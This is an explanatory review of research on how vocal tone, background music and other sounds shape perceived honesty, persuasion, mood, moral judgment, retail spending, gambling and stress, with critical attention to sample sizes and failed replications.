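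Reverse correlation avoids having to guess in advance what trustworthiness sounds like. For a single spoken word, it works like this:

1. A researcher records the word once, in a neutral tone, and divides it into short segments.
2. Software shifts the pitch of each segment up or down by a random amount, and repeats this to make hundreds of versions of the word. The versions have the same speaker and the same sounds, but each has a different melody.
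3. A listener hears two versions at a time and picks the one that sounds more honest. The listener doesn't have to explain why.
4. For each segment, the researcher takes the average pitch shift in the versions that the listener picked and subtracts the average in the versions that the listener rejected.

In symbols, if xⱼ is the pitch shift in segment j, the result for that segment is

kⱼ = mean(xⱼ in picked versions) − mean(xⱼ in rejected versions).

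If the pitch of a segment doesn't affect the listener's choice, the random shifts average out and kⱼ is close to zero. But suppose the last segment is on average 20 cents (hundredths of a semitone) lower than in the original recording when the listener picks a version, and 20 cents higher when the listener rejects it. Then k for that segment is −40 cents, and the listener evidently hears a falling ending as honest. Together, the kⱼ describe the melody that the listener associates with honesty.

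The method needs many trials because the random shifts are large compared with the pattern. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 70 cents, the standard error of kⱼ after n pairs is about 70 × √(2/n) cents. That is about 22 cents after 20 pairs, which could hide most of a 40-cent effect, but about 4 cents after 500.

Emmanuel Ponsot and colleagues used the method in 2018 on the French greeting "bonjour". Listeners heard the word as trustworthy when its pitch rose quickly at the end, and as dominant when its pitch fell. The patterns were much the same for male and female speakers and listeners.

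Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, extended the method to loudness and duration. Some listeners judged how certain the speaker sounded and others judged how honest, and both judgments depended on nearly the same pattern. Speakers sounded certain and honest when they spoke faster and louder and let their pitch fall at the end of the word. Listeners with different native languages responded similarly to the pattern.

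The listeners were probably answering different questions, which would explain why a rising ending made a greeting sound trustworthy but a falling one made a speaker sound honest. A greeting sounds trustworthy when the speaker seems friendly, and a statement sounds honest when the speaker seems to know and mean what they say. A salesperson could use both by greeting a customer with a rising pitch and stating the price with a falling one.

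Because certainty and honesty overlap in how they sound, a truthful but hesitant speaker may sound like a liar, and a practised liar can sound truthful. Goupil and colleagues measured what listeners hear as honest, not how honest people actually sound. In human speakers the two are probably somewhat connected, because people who are unsure or making something up often hesitate. But a synthetic voice can have the same falling ending whether or not the statement is correct.

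### Confidence and persuasion

The reverse-correlation results concern single words. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) used longer messages to study whether ordinary people, without coaching, can change someone's mind with their voices.

Earlier evidence was weak. In a 1974 study, judges rated 900 recordings of counsellors, and the 24 they rated most persuasive were louder than the 15 they rated least persuasive. But the researchers didn't vary loudness, so the more persuasive counsellors might simply have been louder people. Other researchers had sped up recordings or changed their pitch electronically, which shows what a cue does but not whether people use it when they try to persuade. The one earlier experiment that varied speakers' intentions found no effect on listeners, but it had only 43 participants.

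In their first experiment, Van Zant and Berger had 24 speakers read a positive review of a smart television aloud twice, once in their usual manner and once trying to persuade a listener to buy it. The speakers could change their voices however they liked, but not the words. Each participant in a second group heard one recording and rated how likely they would be to buy the television and how satisfied they would be with it. Half of the listeners also read a statement suggesting that the manufacturer had paid the speaker.

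The statement about payment was meant to test why a persuasive tone might work. People often resist persuasion once they notice it. Advertisements that say a product "exceeds your needs" sometimes do worse than ones that say it "meets your needs", and a tagged-on question such as "aren't they?" can make an advertisement less convincing. If a persuasive tone works only because listeners don't notice it, it should stop working once they know the speaker wants to sell them something. If it works by making the speaker sound confident, it should keep working even when they know.

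The four experiments suggested that a persuasive tone of voice works by making the speaker seem confident. Speakers who tried to persuade with their voices changed listeners' attitudes and, in the last experiment, their choices. Tone of voice could persuade even where persuasive wording did not. Listeners could sometimes tell that a speaker was trying to persuade them, but they were still persuaded, because the speaker seemed more confident and no less sincere. They took the confidence as a sign that the speaker believed the message.

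People resist a pushy phrase but not a pushy voice. To explain this, Van Zant and Berger point to earlier research in which people regarded tone as spontaneous and hard to control. Listeners also tend to give the benefit of the doubt to someone who only sounds certain, because that person hasn't made a claim that can turn out to be exaggerated, as they would by saying "I'm absolutely certain". Other researchers found that people went on trusting a confident manner even when they knew the speaker was biased.

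When speakers tried to persuade, they tended to talk louder and vary their volume more, and both made them sound confident. Overall loudness may matter less on a phone, where the listener can turn the volume down, but the variation would remain.

Sad speech is slow, quiet and even, while confident speech is louder and more varied. A company that gives the voice that handles cancellations a sadder tone may therefore make customers feel guiltier, but it may also make a warning like "You'll lose all your saved files" less convincing.

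### Attention, and how to tell the effects apart

Tone can also change how well people listen. A flat voice may lose their attention, and a very fast one may leave them no time to think of objections. Goupil and colleagues report that how well listeners remembered a word depended on whether the speaker sounded certain or doubtful, so tone seems to influence what people take from a message even when they aren't judging the speaker.

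Psychologists often detect changes in attention by varying the quality of the argument. People who listen closely are more impressed by good reasons and less impressed by bad ones, and people who are distracted notice the difference less. Suppose that customers rate from 1 to 7 how likely they are to keep a membership, after a voice gives them either a strong reason (a price cut) or a weak one (a new logo). The ratings might look like this:

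| Voice | Strong reason | Weak reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level voice, for comparison | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| A voice that makes the speaker seem more believable | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| A voice that makes customers listen more closely | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| A voice that distracts customers from the words | 4.5 | 3.5 |

These numbers are invented, and real results would be less tidy because a voice could easily make a speaker more believable and distract listeners at the same time. But if the researchers had tested only the strong reason, the second and third rows would have looked the same.

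Any of these patterns could come from a feeling the customer caught from the voice, so researchers have to test for that feeling separately. They can ask customers how they feel, or measure skin conductance, before and after the voice speaks. They can also have a different person make the offer, because a customer who is still sad or guilty takes that feeling into the next conversation, while one who stayed because the first speaker sounded honest has no such reason to believe the second.

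## How a mood can change a decision

A customer may feel low because soft piano is playing, while the decision they face is whether to keep a membership. Psychologists call such a feeling an incidental emotion, because its cause has nothing to do with the decision it affects. Worry about the price of the membership would be an integral emotion, one that the decision itself arouses. For the piano to change the customer's decision through an incidental emotion, four things have to be true:

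1. The sound changes how the customer feels.
2. The feeling lasts until the customer decides.
3. The customer doesn't trace the feeling to the music and disregard it.
4. The feeling bears on this particular choice.

The piano may fail to influence most customers even if each link is fairly strong. If each of the four links held for 70% of the customers for whom the previous links had held, the piano would influence only about 24% of all customers (0.7⁴).

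### Whether the feeling arises and how long it lasts

Background music competes with whatever else a person is watching or hearing. In *The influence of film music on moral judgments of movie scenes*, Steffens (2018) showed 252 people two film scenes online. In one, three men find a suitcase of money and decide to keep it. In the other, a husband smothers his paralysed wife, who has talked of wanting to die. Some participants watched without music, and others heard pieces that earlier listeners had rated as happy, tense, tender or angry.

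The music produced the intended feeling in only one of four cases, when a happy piece accompanied the discovery of the money. Viewers who felt happier judged the men less harshly, so the music indirectly affected moral judgment in that case. In the other three cases, the music did not produce the intended feeling and so had no such effect, perhaps because the story affected viewers much more than the music did.

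When music does change a mood, the change may not last long. Schulreich, Heussen and colleagues (2014), in *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*, tested 41 people in four laboratory sessions. In each session, participants heard six minutes of happy music, sad music or random tones, or heard nothing, and then spent about ten minutes repeatedly choosing between two lotteries. Right after the music, they picked the riskier lottery an estimated 50.5% of the time if the music was happy and 40.3% if it was sad. By the end of the ten minutes, neither their choices nor how happy they said they felt differed reliably.

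Over the whole ten minutes, people chose the riskier lottery 47.4% of the time after happy music, 46.5% after silence and 43.7% after sad music. The happy music therefore did very little, and most of the difference came from sad music making people cautious. To describe the change, Schulreich and colleagues used a formula for how much weight people give to a probability p:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

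The estimated α was about 0.55 in every condition, while the estimated β was 1.30 after happy music and 1.38 after sad music. With those values, people treated a 50% chance of the larger prize as if it were about 35% after happy music and 32% after sad music. A shift of that size would change the decision only of someone who was already nearly undecided.

Juslin and Västfjäll's estimate of 5 to 40 minutes may be too high for moods like these. A company that wanted to use them would have to ask for a decision within a few minutes or keep the music playing.

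### Four accounts of the last step

Suppose that the customer still feels low when the time comes to decide. Psychologists have several accounts of what the feeling might then do.

*Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) argues that people judge things partly by asking themselves, "How do I feel about this?" The customer may mistake a low mood for a poor opinion of the membership. If the customer realises that the music caused the mood, they should stop treating the mood as evidence about the membership, which psychologists call discounting.

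Gordon Bower and Alice Isen developed a rival account in the late 1970s, in which moods affect decisions through memory. A sad person remembers sad things more easily, so the customer may think of the month when the service kept breaking down. Learning where the mood came from would not erase those memories, so the mood should still affect the decision.

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner objected that both accounts treat all bad feelings alike. Each emotion involves a particular appraisal of the situation, and they proposed that people carry that appraisal over to their next decision. Frightened people tend to feel uncertain and not in control, while angry people tend to feel certain and in control. In their research, frightened people were pessimistic about risks and angry people were optimistic.

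The fourth account concerns how carefully people listen. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, published in the 1980s, people weigh a message's arguments if they are willing and able to think about it. Otherwise they rely on cues such as how confident the speaker sounds. A mood can be one of these cues, but it can also change how much people think. Researchers have often found that people in good moods think less carefully.

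These accounts disagree even about whether the sad piano would help the company:

| Account | Likely effect of the piano on the customer | Result that would support the account |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings as information | The membership seems worse, so the customer cancels | The effect disappears when someone points out the music |
| Mood-congruent memory | The customer remembers bad experiences and cancels | The effect remains, and the customer lists more bad memories |
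| Appraisal tendencies | It depends on the emotion: a guilty customer may stay to make amends, and an angry one may leave | Two equally unpleasant emotions have different effects |
| Elaboration likelihood model | The customer weighs the company's reasons more carefully | Strong and weak reasons differ more in their effect |

If the piano only made customers sad, it could easily cost the company money.

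### The weather study

Schwarz and Clore designed two experiments to decide between the first two accounts, and published them in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproof room. The researchers told some of them that earlier students had complained of feeling tense and depressed there. The participants then described a happy or sad event from their past in detail and rated how satisfied they were with their lives.

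Sad participants who could attribute their mood to the room discounted it. This is hard to reconcile with the memory account, because these participants had just spent a long time recalling something sad. Happy participants did not discount their mood. Schwarz and Clore suggest this is because people feel less need to explain a good mood.

In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretended to be calling from out of town, and asked about life satisfaction. People were more satisfied on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" Again, only the people in worse moods corrected for their mood.

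Later researchers could not find the effect of weather. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, where the effect was close to zero. Lucas and Lawless studied a million Americans and also found no effect, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. The original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Simonsohn points out that this is larger than the roughly 1.5-point gap between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse.

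The surveys had no question like the one about the weather, so they could not test discounting. Schwarz objected that his study was about mistaking the cause of a mood, and that the surveys didn't measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the theory could still be right. He also notes that weather has a tiny effect on mood. If so, the weather barely changed respondents' moods, and the surveys provide little evidence about whether mood affects judgment.

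But the 1983 study is weak evidence for discounting too. It divided people by two kinds of weather and three versions of the opening question, which left only about 14 in each group. Given how much their answers varied, the difference between a sunny and a rainy group has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Discounting is measured by how much that difference shrinks when the interviewer mentions the weather, and this change has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

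### Whether it helps to tell people about the music

An experiment with music resembles the weather study more closely than the surveys do. In *Mood, Awareness, and Product Evaluation*, Gorn, Goldberg and Basu (1993) used music to put people in a good or bad mood and had them rate the stereo speakers playing it. People in good moods rated the speakers higher, but the two groups' ratings did not differ when the researchers had made people aware that the music was the source of their mood.

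This gives some support for disclosure, but only people in good moods corrected their ratings. Gorn and colleagues concluded that people in bad moods may have a limited ability to make that correction. Schwarz and Clore found instead that people in bad moods corrected their ratings and people in good moods did not. A notice about the music might therefore protect customers from the influence of cheerful music but not sad music, or the other way round, and it isn't clear from these experiments which.

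The wording of the disclosure would probably matter as well. Customers need to know that the music may be affecting their mood, and "This call contains AI-generated music" discloses only that AI made it. They also need to know early enough to listen carefully, because a customer who paid little attention to a weak argument under the influence of a cheerful tune can't go back and examine it after the call.

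An emotion caused by a voice can be harder to discount than a mood caused by background music. Schwarz and Clore argue that moods spread easily to unrelated judgments because people seldom notice their source. But a customer who feels guilty after hearing a disappointed voice will think the guilt is about cancelling. They therefore have no reason to discount it, and a notice about background music would not give them one.

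### Risk

A feeling that lasts until someone makes a decision may still not affect it. In *Risk ON / Risk OFF*, Halko and Kaustia (2015) asked teenagers in Helsinki to bring four songs they loved and four they disliked, and analysed the results of 23 of them. Each teenager accepted or rejected 256 gambles with an even chance of winning up to 4 euros or losing up to 2, and the researchers played out five of them for real money. The teenagers accepted 54.1% of gambles with favourite music, 51.4% in silence and 47.4% with disliked music. Each teenager faced 64 gambles with each kind of music, so on average they accepted about four more with songs they loved than with songs they disliked.

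Eminem, Rihanna and Guns N' Roses appeared on both the loved and the disliked lists, so the effect depended on the listener's taste, not the style of music. A company would have to know a customer's taste to produce the effect reliably.

None of the usual accounts fits these results well. The gambles were so simple that memories could hardly have affected people's choices. The teenagers showed less of the common bias towards avoiding losses when they heard their favourite songs, but they should have shown more if good moods make people think less carefully. Halko and Kaustia also rejected the idea that the music made the teenagers more optimistic, because people mainly distort probabilities near 0 and 100%. But Schulreich and colleagues' estimates differ at 50% too, so optimism could explain part of the effect.

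Halko and Kaustia suggest that favourite music makes winning money more enjoyable, as ketchup makes french fries more enjoyable. If so, the teenagers were not mistaken about their feelings, and pointing out the music would not have changed their choices.

Arousal may affect decisions separately from pleasantness. *Contextual Factors Affecting Risky Decision Making* cites experiments in which faster music led people to bet more quickly and to prefer smaller, sooner rewards to larger, later ones.

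### Moral judgment

A sound can strongly affect how people feel without changing what they decide. *Does listening to music change peoples' moral beliefs?* (Pypno-Blajda, 2025) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 66 Dutch students had to steer towards either one person or five. Harsh electronic noise upset some of them and widened their pupils, but they made the same choices as the students who heard no music. Most participants saved the five, which left little room for a mood to change the outcome.

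Other experiments did find effects. Ziv, Hoftman and Geyer (2012) played students radio advertisements for dishonest services, such as a website that sold ready-made essays. In two experiments (62 and 120 students), those who heard cheerful music behind the advertisement were less likely to call the dishonesty wrong than those who heard no music, and they remembered less of the advertisement. In a third (67 students), those who heard a sad adagio were more likely to call the dishonesty wrong than those who heard cheerful Mozart, and they remembered more. This fits the idea that people in good moods listen less carefully, although the Mozart may have been more distracting.

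Different pleasant feelings can have different effects. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2018) ran six experiments with 727 participants for *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments*. Happy music made people less sensitive to moral norms, while sad and angry music had no reliable effect. *Effects of Sadness and Fear on Moral Judgments in Public Emergency Events* suggests that the sad music may have aroused too little sadness to have an effect.

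*In the Rhythm of Morality* reports an experiment by Pypno-Blajda and three colleagues with 264 American and 264 Chinese participants. Those who heard their national anthem felt prouder and were less willing to approve of harming one person for the greater good. Happiness apparently weakened people's attachment to moral rules and pride strengthened it, which is consistent with the appraisal account. But an anthem also reminds people of their country, and that could have influenced their judgments without changing how they felt.

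### Compliance without a change in mood

*Background positive music increases people's willingness to do others harm* (Jarrett, 2015) describes Naomi Ziv's experiments on compliance, which produced some of the largest effects. Ziv had 120 students underline vowels in a text, either in silence or with pleasant music. With the music still playing, the experimenter asked each student to phone a woman who had come in to earn a course credit and tell her, falsely, that he had left. He told the students that he didn't feel like seeing her. Of the students who heard music, 65.6% agreed, compared with 40% of those in silence. In a second experiment with 63 people, 81.8% of those who heard music agreed to a similar request, compared with 33% of those who didn't.

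If the four groups in the first experiment were equal in size, only 30 students worked in silence, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 45 percentage points. Jarrett reports that only the two familiar songs were associated with greater compliance. If so, newly generated music might not increase compliance.

The music did not change the students' moods, at least as measured by a questionnaire. Ziv speculates that sharing familiar, pleasant music made the students feel closer to the experimenter. Pypno-Blajda also found a sign that music can affect people other than through mood. A happy piece made Chinese participants attach less importance to fairness and authority, but a picture that made people just as happy did not. Testing a voice product only by asking customers about their moods could miss effects like these.

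## Background music and sound in advertising, shops and casinos

Shops can study the effect of music by counting what people buy instead of asking how they feel, but sales alone are not enough to identify the cause. If a shop sells more on days with slow music, its customers may have felt calmer, walked more slowly or thought better of the goods. Researchers have mostly tested three causes: conditioning, in which liking for the music carries over to the product; changes in how fast people move; and association, in which the music brings a related product to mind.

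### Conditioning

*The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior* (Gorn, 1982) reports the best-known experiment on advertising music. Students saw a slide of a cheap pen, either light blue or beige, while they heard a minute of music. The music was either a song from the film *Grease*, which other students had liked, or classical Indian music, which they had disliked. Each student then chose a pen in one of the two colours as a thank-you gift. After the liked music, 79% took the colour on the slide, compared with 30% after the disliked music.

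Gorn explained this as classical conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound that had often preceded food. Here the pen corresponds to the sound and the music to the food. In a second experiment, Gorn advertised one pen with music and the other with facts. Students who knew in advance that they would choose a pen mostly took the one advertised with facts (71%), while students who didn't know mostly took the one advertised with music (63%). Music apparently worked best on people who weren't thinking about the choice, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict.

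But Pavlov paired the sound with food many times, and Gorn paired the pen with music once. In *The Effects of Background Music in Advertising* (1989), Kellaris and Cox asked whether the students had guessed what Gorn hoped to find. Gorn had told them that an advertising agency was choosing music for a pen commercial. He also had them choose a colour by walking to one side of the room or the other, which drew attention to the choice.

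Kellaris and Cox therefore hid the choice in their first experiment. They showed 299 students a yellow pen while playing either Mozart, which the students liked (6.01 out of 7), or Milhaud, which they didn't (1.37). Then they passed round a box of yellow and white pens and asked each student to fill in a questionnaire with the pen they had taken. The yellow pens wrote in blue and the white pens in black, so the ink showed which pen each student had chosen. The music made no difference: 56% took a yellow pen after Mozart and 59% after Milhaud.

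Next, they described Gorn's procedure to 136 other students, without playing any music, and asked them to act as if they had gone through it. These students took the advertised colour 64% of the time when they imagined pleasant music and 36% when they imagined unpleasant music. Of the students they questioned afterwards, 29% correctly guessed the hypothesis. People can evidently produce a result like Gorn's without any conditioning.

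The third experiment fits neither explanation well. Kellaris and Cox repeated Gorn's procedure with 88 students, using the Beatles' "Twist and Shout" and a raga by Ravi Shankar. The students took the advertised colour 54% of the time after the Beatles and 49% after the raga. If the procedure had pushed Gorn's students towards the expected answer, it should have done the same here. With only 88 students, the true difference could be anywhere from about −16 to +26 percentage points, which rules out a gap as large as Gorn's 49 points but not a modest one.

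Other attempts have also found little or no effect. Pitt and Abratt (1988), in *Music in Advertisements for Unmentionable Products*, found that the method did not work for products people are embarrassed to discuss. Ivar Vermeulen and colleagues failed to replicate the effect in 2014. Vermeulen and Beukeboom (2015), in *Effects of Music in Advertising*, then tested people individually instead of in a classroom. They found a weak effect for products people choose without much thought, and none for products people care about more.

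A single pairing of music and product therefore has little or no effect. Repeated pairing has better support, and Kellaris and Cox cite experiments in which it worked under more favourable conditions. So the failed replications are not evidence that a tune an app plays every day has no effect.

The advertising industry's own evidence is no more favourable to music. *Effectiveness of music in advertising*, published by WARC, a company that collects research for advertisers, cites a 2008 review by the market research firm Millward Brown, which found that advertisements with music were slightly more enjoyable but no more persuasive. The review did not separate good choices of music from bad ones, so some choices may have helped while others did harm.

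### Pace

In 1982 Ronald Milliman varied the music in an American supermarket over nine weeks. According to GEMA's *The Influence of Instore Music on Sales* (2023), the shop took an average of $16,740 a day with slow music, 38% more than the $12,113 it took with fast music. Sales on days without music were in between. GEMA collects licence fees for music in Germany, so it has a reason to publicise large effects, but other researchers quote the same 38%.

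Customers also walked more slowly when the music was slow. Milliman reasoned that slower shoppers see more goods and therefore buy more. Slow music could have this effect without changing how shoppers feel, though it could also have relaxed them.

In 1986 Milliman tried the same thing in a restaurant. With slow music, diners stayed 11 minutes longer on average. Their spending on food hardly changed, from $55.12 to $55.81, but their spending on drinks rose from $21.62 to $30.47, making the total bill about 12% larger. This fits the pace account well, because people usually order food early in a meal but can keep ordering drinks for as long as they stay.

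Longer visits don't always mean more spending, though. GEMA also describes a 1966 experiment by Smith and Curnow, who observed 1,100 customers in two supermarkets. Loud music made people leave sooner, but they bought faster and the shops' total sales stayed the same. *Effects of music in service environments* (Herrington, 1996) found no effect of tempo or volume in another supermarket, but shoppers' time and spending depended on whether they liked the music.

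Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues (2011), in *It is all in the mix*, tested whether the effect of music's tempo on sales depends on its mode (major or minor). They used software to estimate the tempo and mode of 330 pop and rock songs, had a musicologist correct the errors, and made four playlists of 24 songs. Three Swiss department stores played the lists over four weeks. Sales were 12% higher with slow music than with fast music when the songs were in a minor key, but tempo made no difference when they were in a major key.

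The researchers offered two explanations. People tend to enjoy familiar combinations, such as slow minor music and fast major music, more than unusual ones. Or the slow minor songs may have made customers a little sad, and other experiments had found that sad people sometimes spend more. If the second explanation is right, a shop could profit from making its customers feel worse. But Knoferle and colleagues did not measure customers' moods, so they could not choose between the two.

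Their 12% is also less certain than it looks. All three stores played the same list on the same day, and the experiment lasted only 12 days, so each list was played on only three days. The analysis treated each hour at each of 60 checkouts as a separate observation. That gives thousands of observations, but anything else that brought in customers on one of those three days could have affected every checkout at once. The researchers adjusted for the weather, the week and the day of the week, which accounts for only some of these possibilities. They argued that their estimate was still more realistic than Milliman's, because he had not reported any such adjustments.

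A much larger experiment suggests that tempo matters even less. *Background Music in Retail* (Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman, 2025) reports on a beauty retailer that assigned 70 of its Dutch stores to slow music and 70 to fast music for six weeks in 2024. A professional company designed playlists that differed only in tempo. Average sales were slightly lower with slow music, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval corresponds to an increase of only roughly 13% with slow music in the smaller types of store. The results therefore rule out a 38% effect for this chain, but not an effect of a few per cent.

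Krywuczky and colleagues found that slow music increased sales to members of the retailer's loyalty scheme (p = 0.013). They suggest that members browse more, or connect the shop more closely with its atmosphere. This result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The researchers tested at least four outcomes, and correcting for that would raise the p-value to about 0.05. The figure for sales to members was also lowest in the busiest stores, which suggests that it is a share of total sales rather than an amount. If so, it could have risen because other customers bought less.

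The University of Bath's *In-store music makes supermarket shoppers spend more* (2023) describes field experiments covering about 150,000 shopping trips at a Swedish supermarket chain. Music raised spending by more than 10% from Monday to Thursday, but not at the weekend. Instrumental background music and current pop songs worked equally well.

The researchers think music has more effect on weekdays because people are mentally tired, so pleasant music improves their mood more and they examine their purchases less. *Understanding How Music Influences Shopping on Weekdays and Weekends* (2022) reports that a further experiment supported this explanation. However, the shops could not assign customers to a day of the week, and weekday and weekend shoppers may differ in ways besides tiredness. If tiredness is the cause, a voice assistant's background music could influence customers more when they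 call after a long day at work.

### Association

Music can also influence a choice by reminding people of something. In *The influence of in-store music on wine selections*, North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999) displayed French and German wines in an English supermarket and played French or German music from the display on alternate days for two weeks. They used four wines from each country, matched for price and sweetness. According to The New York Times (1997), they also swapped the bottles' positions halfway through, in case customers preferred one end of the shelf.

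The Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* gives the number of bottles sold:

| | French wine | German wine | French share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French accordion music | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| German music | 12 | 22 | 35% |

Accordion music may work by activating customers' knowledge of France, so that French wine comes to mind more easily. Mood and pace don't explain the result well, because a customer who felt happier or walked more slowly might buy more wine but would have no reason to choose wine from a different country. Customers who answered a questionnaire generally preferred French wine and were mostly unaware that the music had affected them.

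This is a large effect from a small experiment. If each bottle were an independent choice, the difference of 48 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 29 to 67 points. The true uncertainty is greater, because some customers probably bought more than one bottle and the music changed only once a day. The shop also decorated the display with French and German flags. Music alone might have had a smaller effect, because customers who noticed the matching flag had two reminders of the same country.

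Music can evoke a price range as well as a place. For *The influence of background music on shopping behavior*, Areni and Kim alternated classical music and Top 40 hits in an American wine shop for two months. Customers spent more when classical music played because they chose more expensive wine, though they did not buy more bottles. GEMA reports that spending rose from $2.18 to $7.43 per customer, but the researchers observed only 64 customers, and a few expensive bottles could account for much of the difference.

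A later laboratory experiment tested whether classical music makes everything seem worth more or only certain things. The Association for Psychological Science's *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior* describes how North and colleagues showed products to 180 Scottish students who were listening to classical music, country music or nothing. As the researchers expected, classical music generally raised what students said they would pay for products that signal status, such as cologne and gold earrings, and country music did the same for useful products, such as toothbrushes. The wine experiments are more convincing evidence that music affects spending, because customers in them spent their own money.

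Advertisers can influence customers more precisely through the associations music carries than through the mood it creates. Music can help sell a particular wine by making customers think of the right country, without having to change how they feel. An AI music generator could supply a suitable tune for every product on a shelf, as long as customers shared the association.

### Music in political advertisements

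Political campaigns use music to try to change votes by evoking particular emotions. During the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts, the political scientist Ted Brader tested whether this works. He showed 286 adults a recorded news programme containing an advertisement for one of the two candidates. The advertisement's script was either hopeful or worrying.

Brader kept the words of each script the same and changed only the music and pictures. Half of the people given the hopeful script heard it with uplifting music and colourful pictures of children. Half of those given the worrying script heard it with tense, discordant music and grainy pictures of crime and drugs. The other half of each group heard the same script with plainer pictures and no such music.

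The enthusiastic version made people more interested in the campaign, more willing to vote and more reliant on the preferences they already had. The frightening version made people rely on those preferences less, and they became more open to the advertisement's argument and more interested in news about the subject. A campaign that is ahead might therefore want to make its supporters enthusiastic, while one that is behind might want to frighten its opponent's supporters into reconsidering.

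Brader's results fit the view that different emotions affect decisions in different ways, but they don't show what the music contributed. He always changed the music and the pictures together, so the pictures may have caused most of the effect. In Steffens's experiment with film scenes, adding music to the same pictures usually didn't change viewers' feelings. Brader also used frightening music only with the worrying script and uplifting music only with the hopeful one. A frightening soundtrack might have a different effect on a hopeful message, or seem ridiculous.

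An experiment that separated these causes would need every combination of two scripts, two sets of pictures and two soundtracks. That makes eight groups, with only about 36 of the 286 people in each. Brader's choice was reasonable for testing whether emotional advertisements work at all, but his experiments are not evidence that music alone changes votes.

### Slot machines and losses that sound like wins

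Modern slot machines let a player bet on many lines at once. If someone bets one cent on each of 20 lines and one line pays five cents, the player has lost 15 cents, but the machine flashes and plays a winning jingle. Mike Dixon and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada call this a loss disguised as a win.

In a 2010 experiment, 40 inexperienced players sweated about as much after losses disguised as wins as after real wins, and more than after ordinary losses. This suggests that the players responded physically to the disguised losses as if they were wins, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the jingle because the sights and sounds came together.

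In 2014, the Waterloo group isolated the effect of sound by having 96 gamblers play a simulated slot machine in two sessions, one with winning sounds and one without. The players overestimated how often they had won by about 15% without the sounds and 24% with them. Most preferred to play with the sounds on.

A 2015 experiment by the same research group had 157 people play 300 spins each and varied only the sound that followed a disguised loss. One group of players heard the usual winning sounds, another heard nothing, and the third heard the negative sound that also followed an ordinary loss. The players then classified example spins as wins or losses. Most who had heard the winning sounds called the disguised losses wins, while most who had heard the negative sound called them losses. The group that heard the winning sounds also greatly overestimated how often they had come out ahead.

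The physical evidence was less consistent this time, so the effect on players' beliefs is clearer than the effect on their excitement. Players' heart rates slowed after disguised losses much as they did after wins, but their skin conductance resembled that after ordinary losses.

This makes the winning jingle unlike most background music. Players learn that it means they have won, so playing it after a loss falsely signals a win. A shopping app could do the same by playing a cheerful chime whenever a customer accepts a worse offer. This is also easier to remedy than a mood, because a different sound corrects the mistake. Since October 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission has barred online slots from celebrating a payout that is no larger than the stake.

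Such sounds may also make people take larger risks, but this is less certain. In an experiment with 131 participants, Mariya Cherkasova and colleagues (2018) added casino-like sights and sounds to the wins in two gambling games. In a game that displayed the odds, people who played with these effects chose riskier bets and paid less attention to the odds. In the other game, where players had to learn from experience which cards paid best, the effects made no difference. The experiment again combined sound with pictures.

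### Natural sound and stress

The sound of water or birdsong seems to help people recover from stress. Jesper Alvarsson and colleagues (2010) gave 40 people a stressful arithmetic task, then played a recording of a fountain and birds or one of three kinds of noise. Skin conductance recovered 9% to 37% faster with the natural sounds, depending on the noise they were compared with. Variation in the time between heartbeats, another measure of stress, showed no difference.

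Rachel Buxton and colleagues (2021) pooled 18 studies and found that natural sounds reduced stress and annoyance by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. That is larger than most effects of background music in shops, but many of these studies compared natural sounds with traffic or other noise, so part of the benefit may come from not hearing the noise. A comparison with silence would be more useful, because a company that adds birdsong to a phone call is usually replacing silence.

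These recordings seem to be among the less worrying uses of sound, because people generally recognise them and can ask for them to stop. But a relaxed customer might examine a contract less carefully, as people in good moods do in some experiments. The stress studies didn't test decisions like this.

### Sounds that people cannot consciously hear

Customers in the wine experiment could hear the accordion, even if they didn't realise that it affected them. The Los Angeles Times was therefore wrong to report the experiment as evidence for subliminal advertising, which uses messages that people cannot consciously perceive. Some laws specifically ban subliminal audio, although the evidence that it works is far weaker than the evidence for audible music.

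Anthony Greenwald, Eric Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) tested commercial self-help tapes that supposedly had messages hidden under music or natural sounds. Some were sold to improve memory and others to raise self-esteem. They gave each of 237 volunteers a tape to use every day for about a month, but swapped the labels on half of the tapes. Neither the volunteers nor the people who tested them knew which tape was which.

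Volunteers' test scores rose somewhat in both memory and self-esteem, whichever tape they had. They did not improve specifically in the area the tape's messages targeted, as they should have if the messages worked, or in the area on the label, as they should have if belief worked. More than a third nevertheless believed they had improved in the area on the label. People who praise a subliminal tape may therefore be reporting the improvement its label led them to expect.

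The messages on subliminal tapes may not reach the listener. When Philip Merikle (1988) asked people to distinguish tapes with subliminal messages from tapes without them, they did no better than guessing. A sound that people can't report hearing can still affect them slightly, but the brain can't respond to words that the music has drowned out completely.

Some sellers make similar claims for binaural beats, although these are audible. If headphones play a tone of 400 hertz (vibrations per second) in one ear and 410 hertz in the other, many people hear a single tone that pulses ten times a second. The pulse arises in the brain stem, which compares the signals from the two ears. Sellers claim that the brain's electrical rhythms then synchronise with the pulse, and that this makes the listener calm or alert, depending on the pulse's speed.

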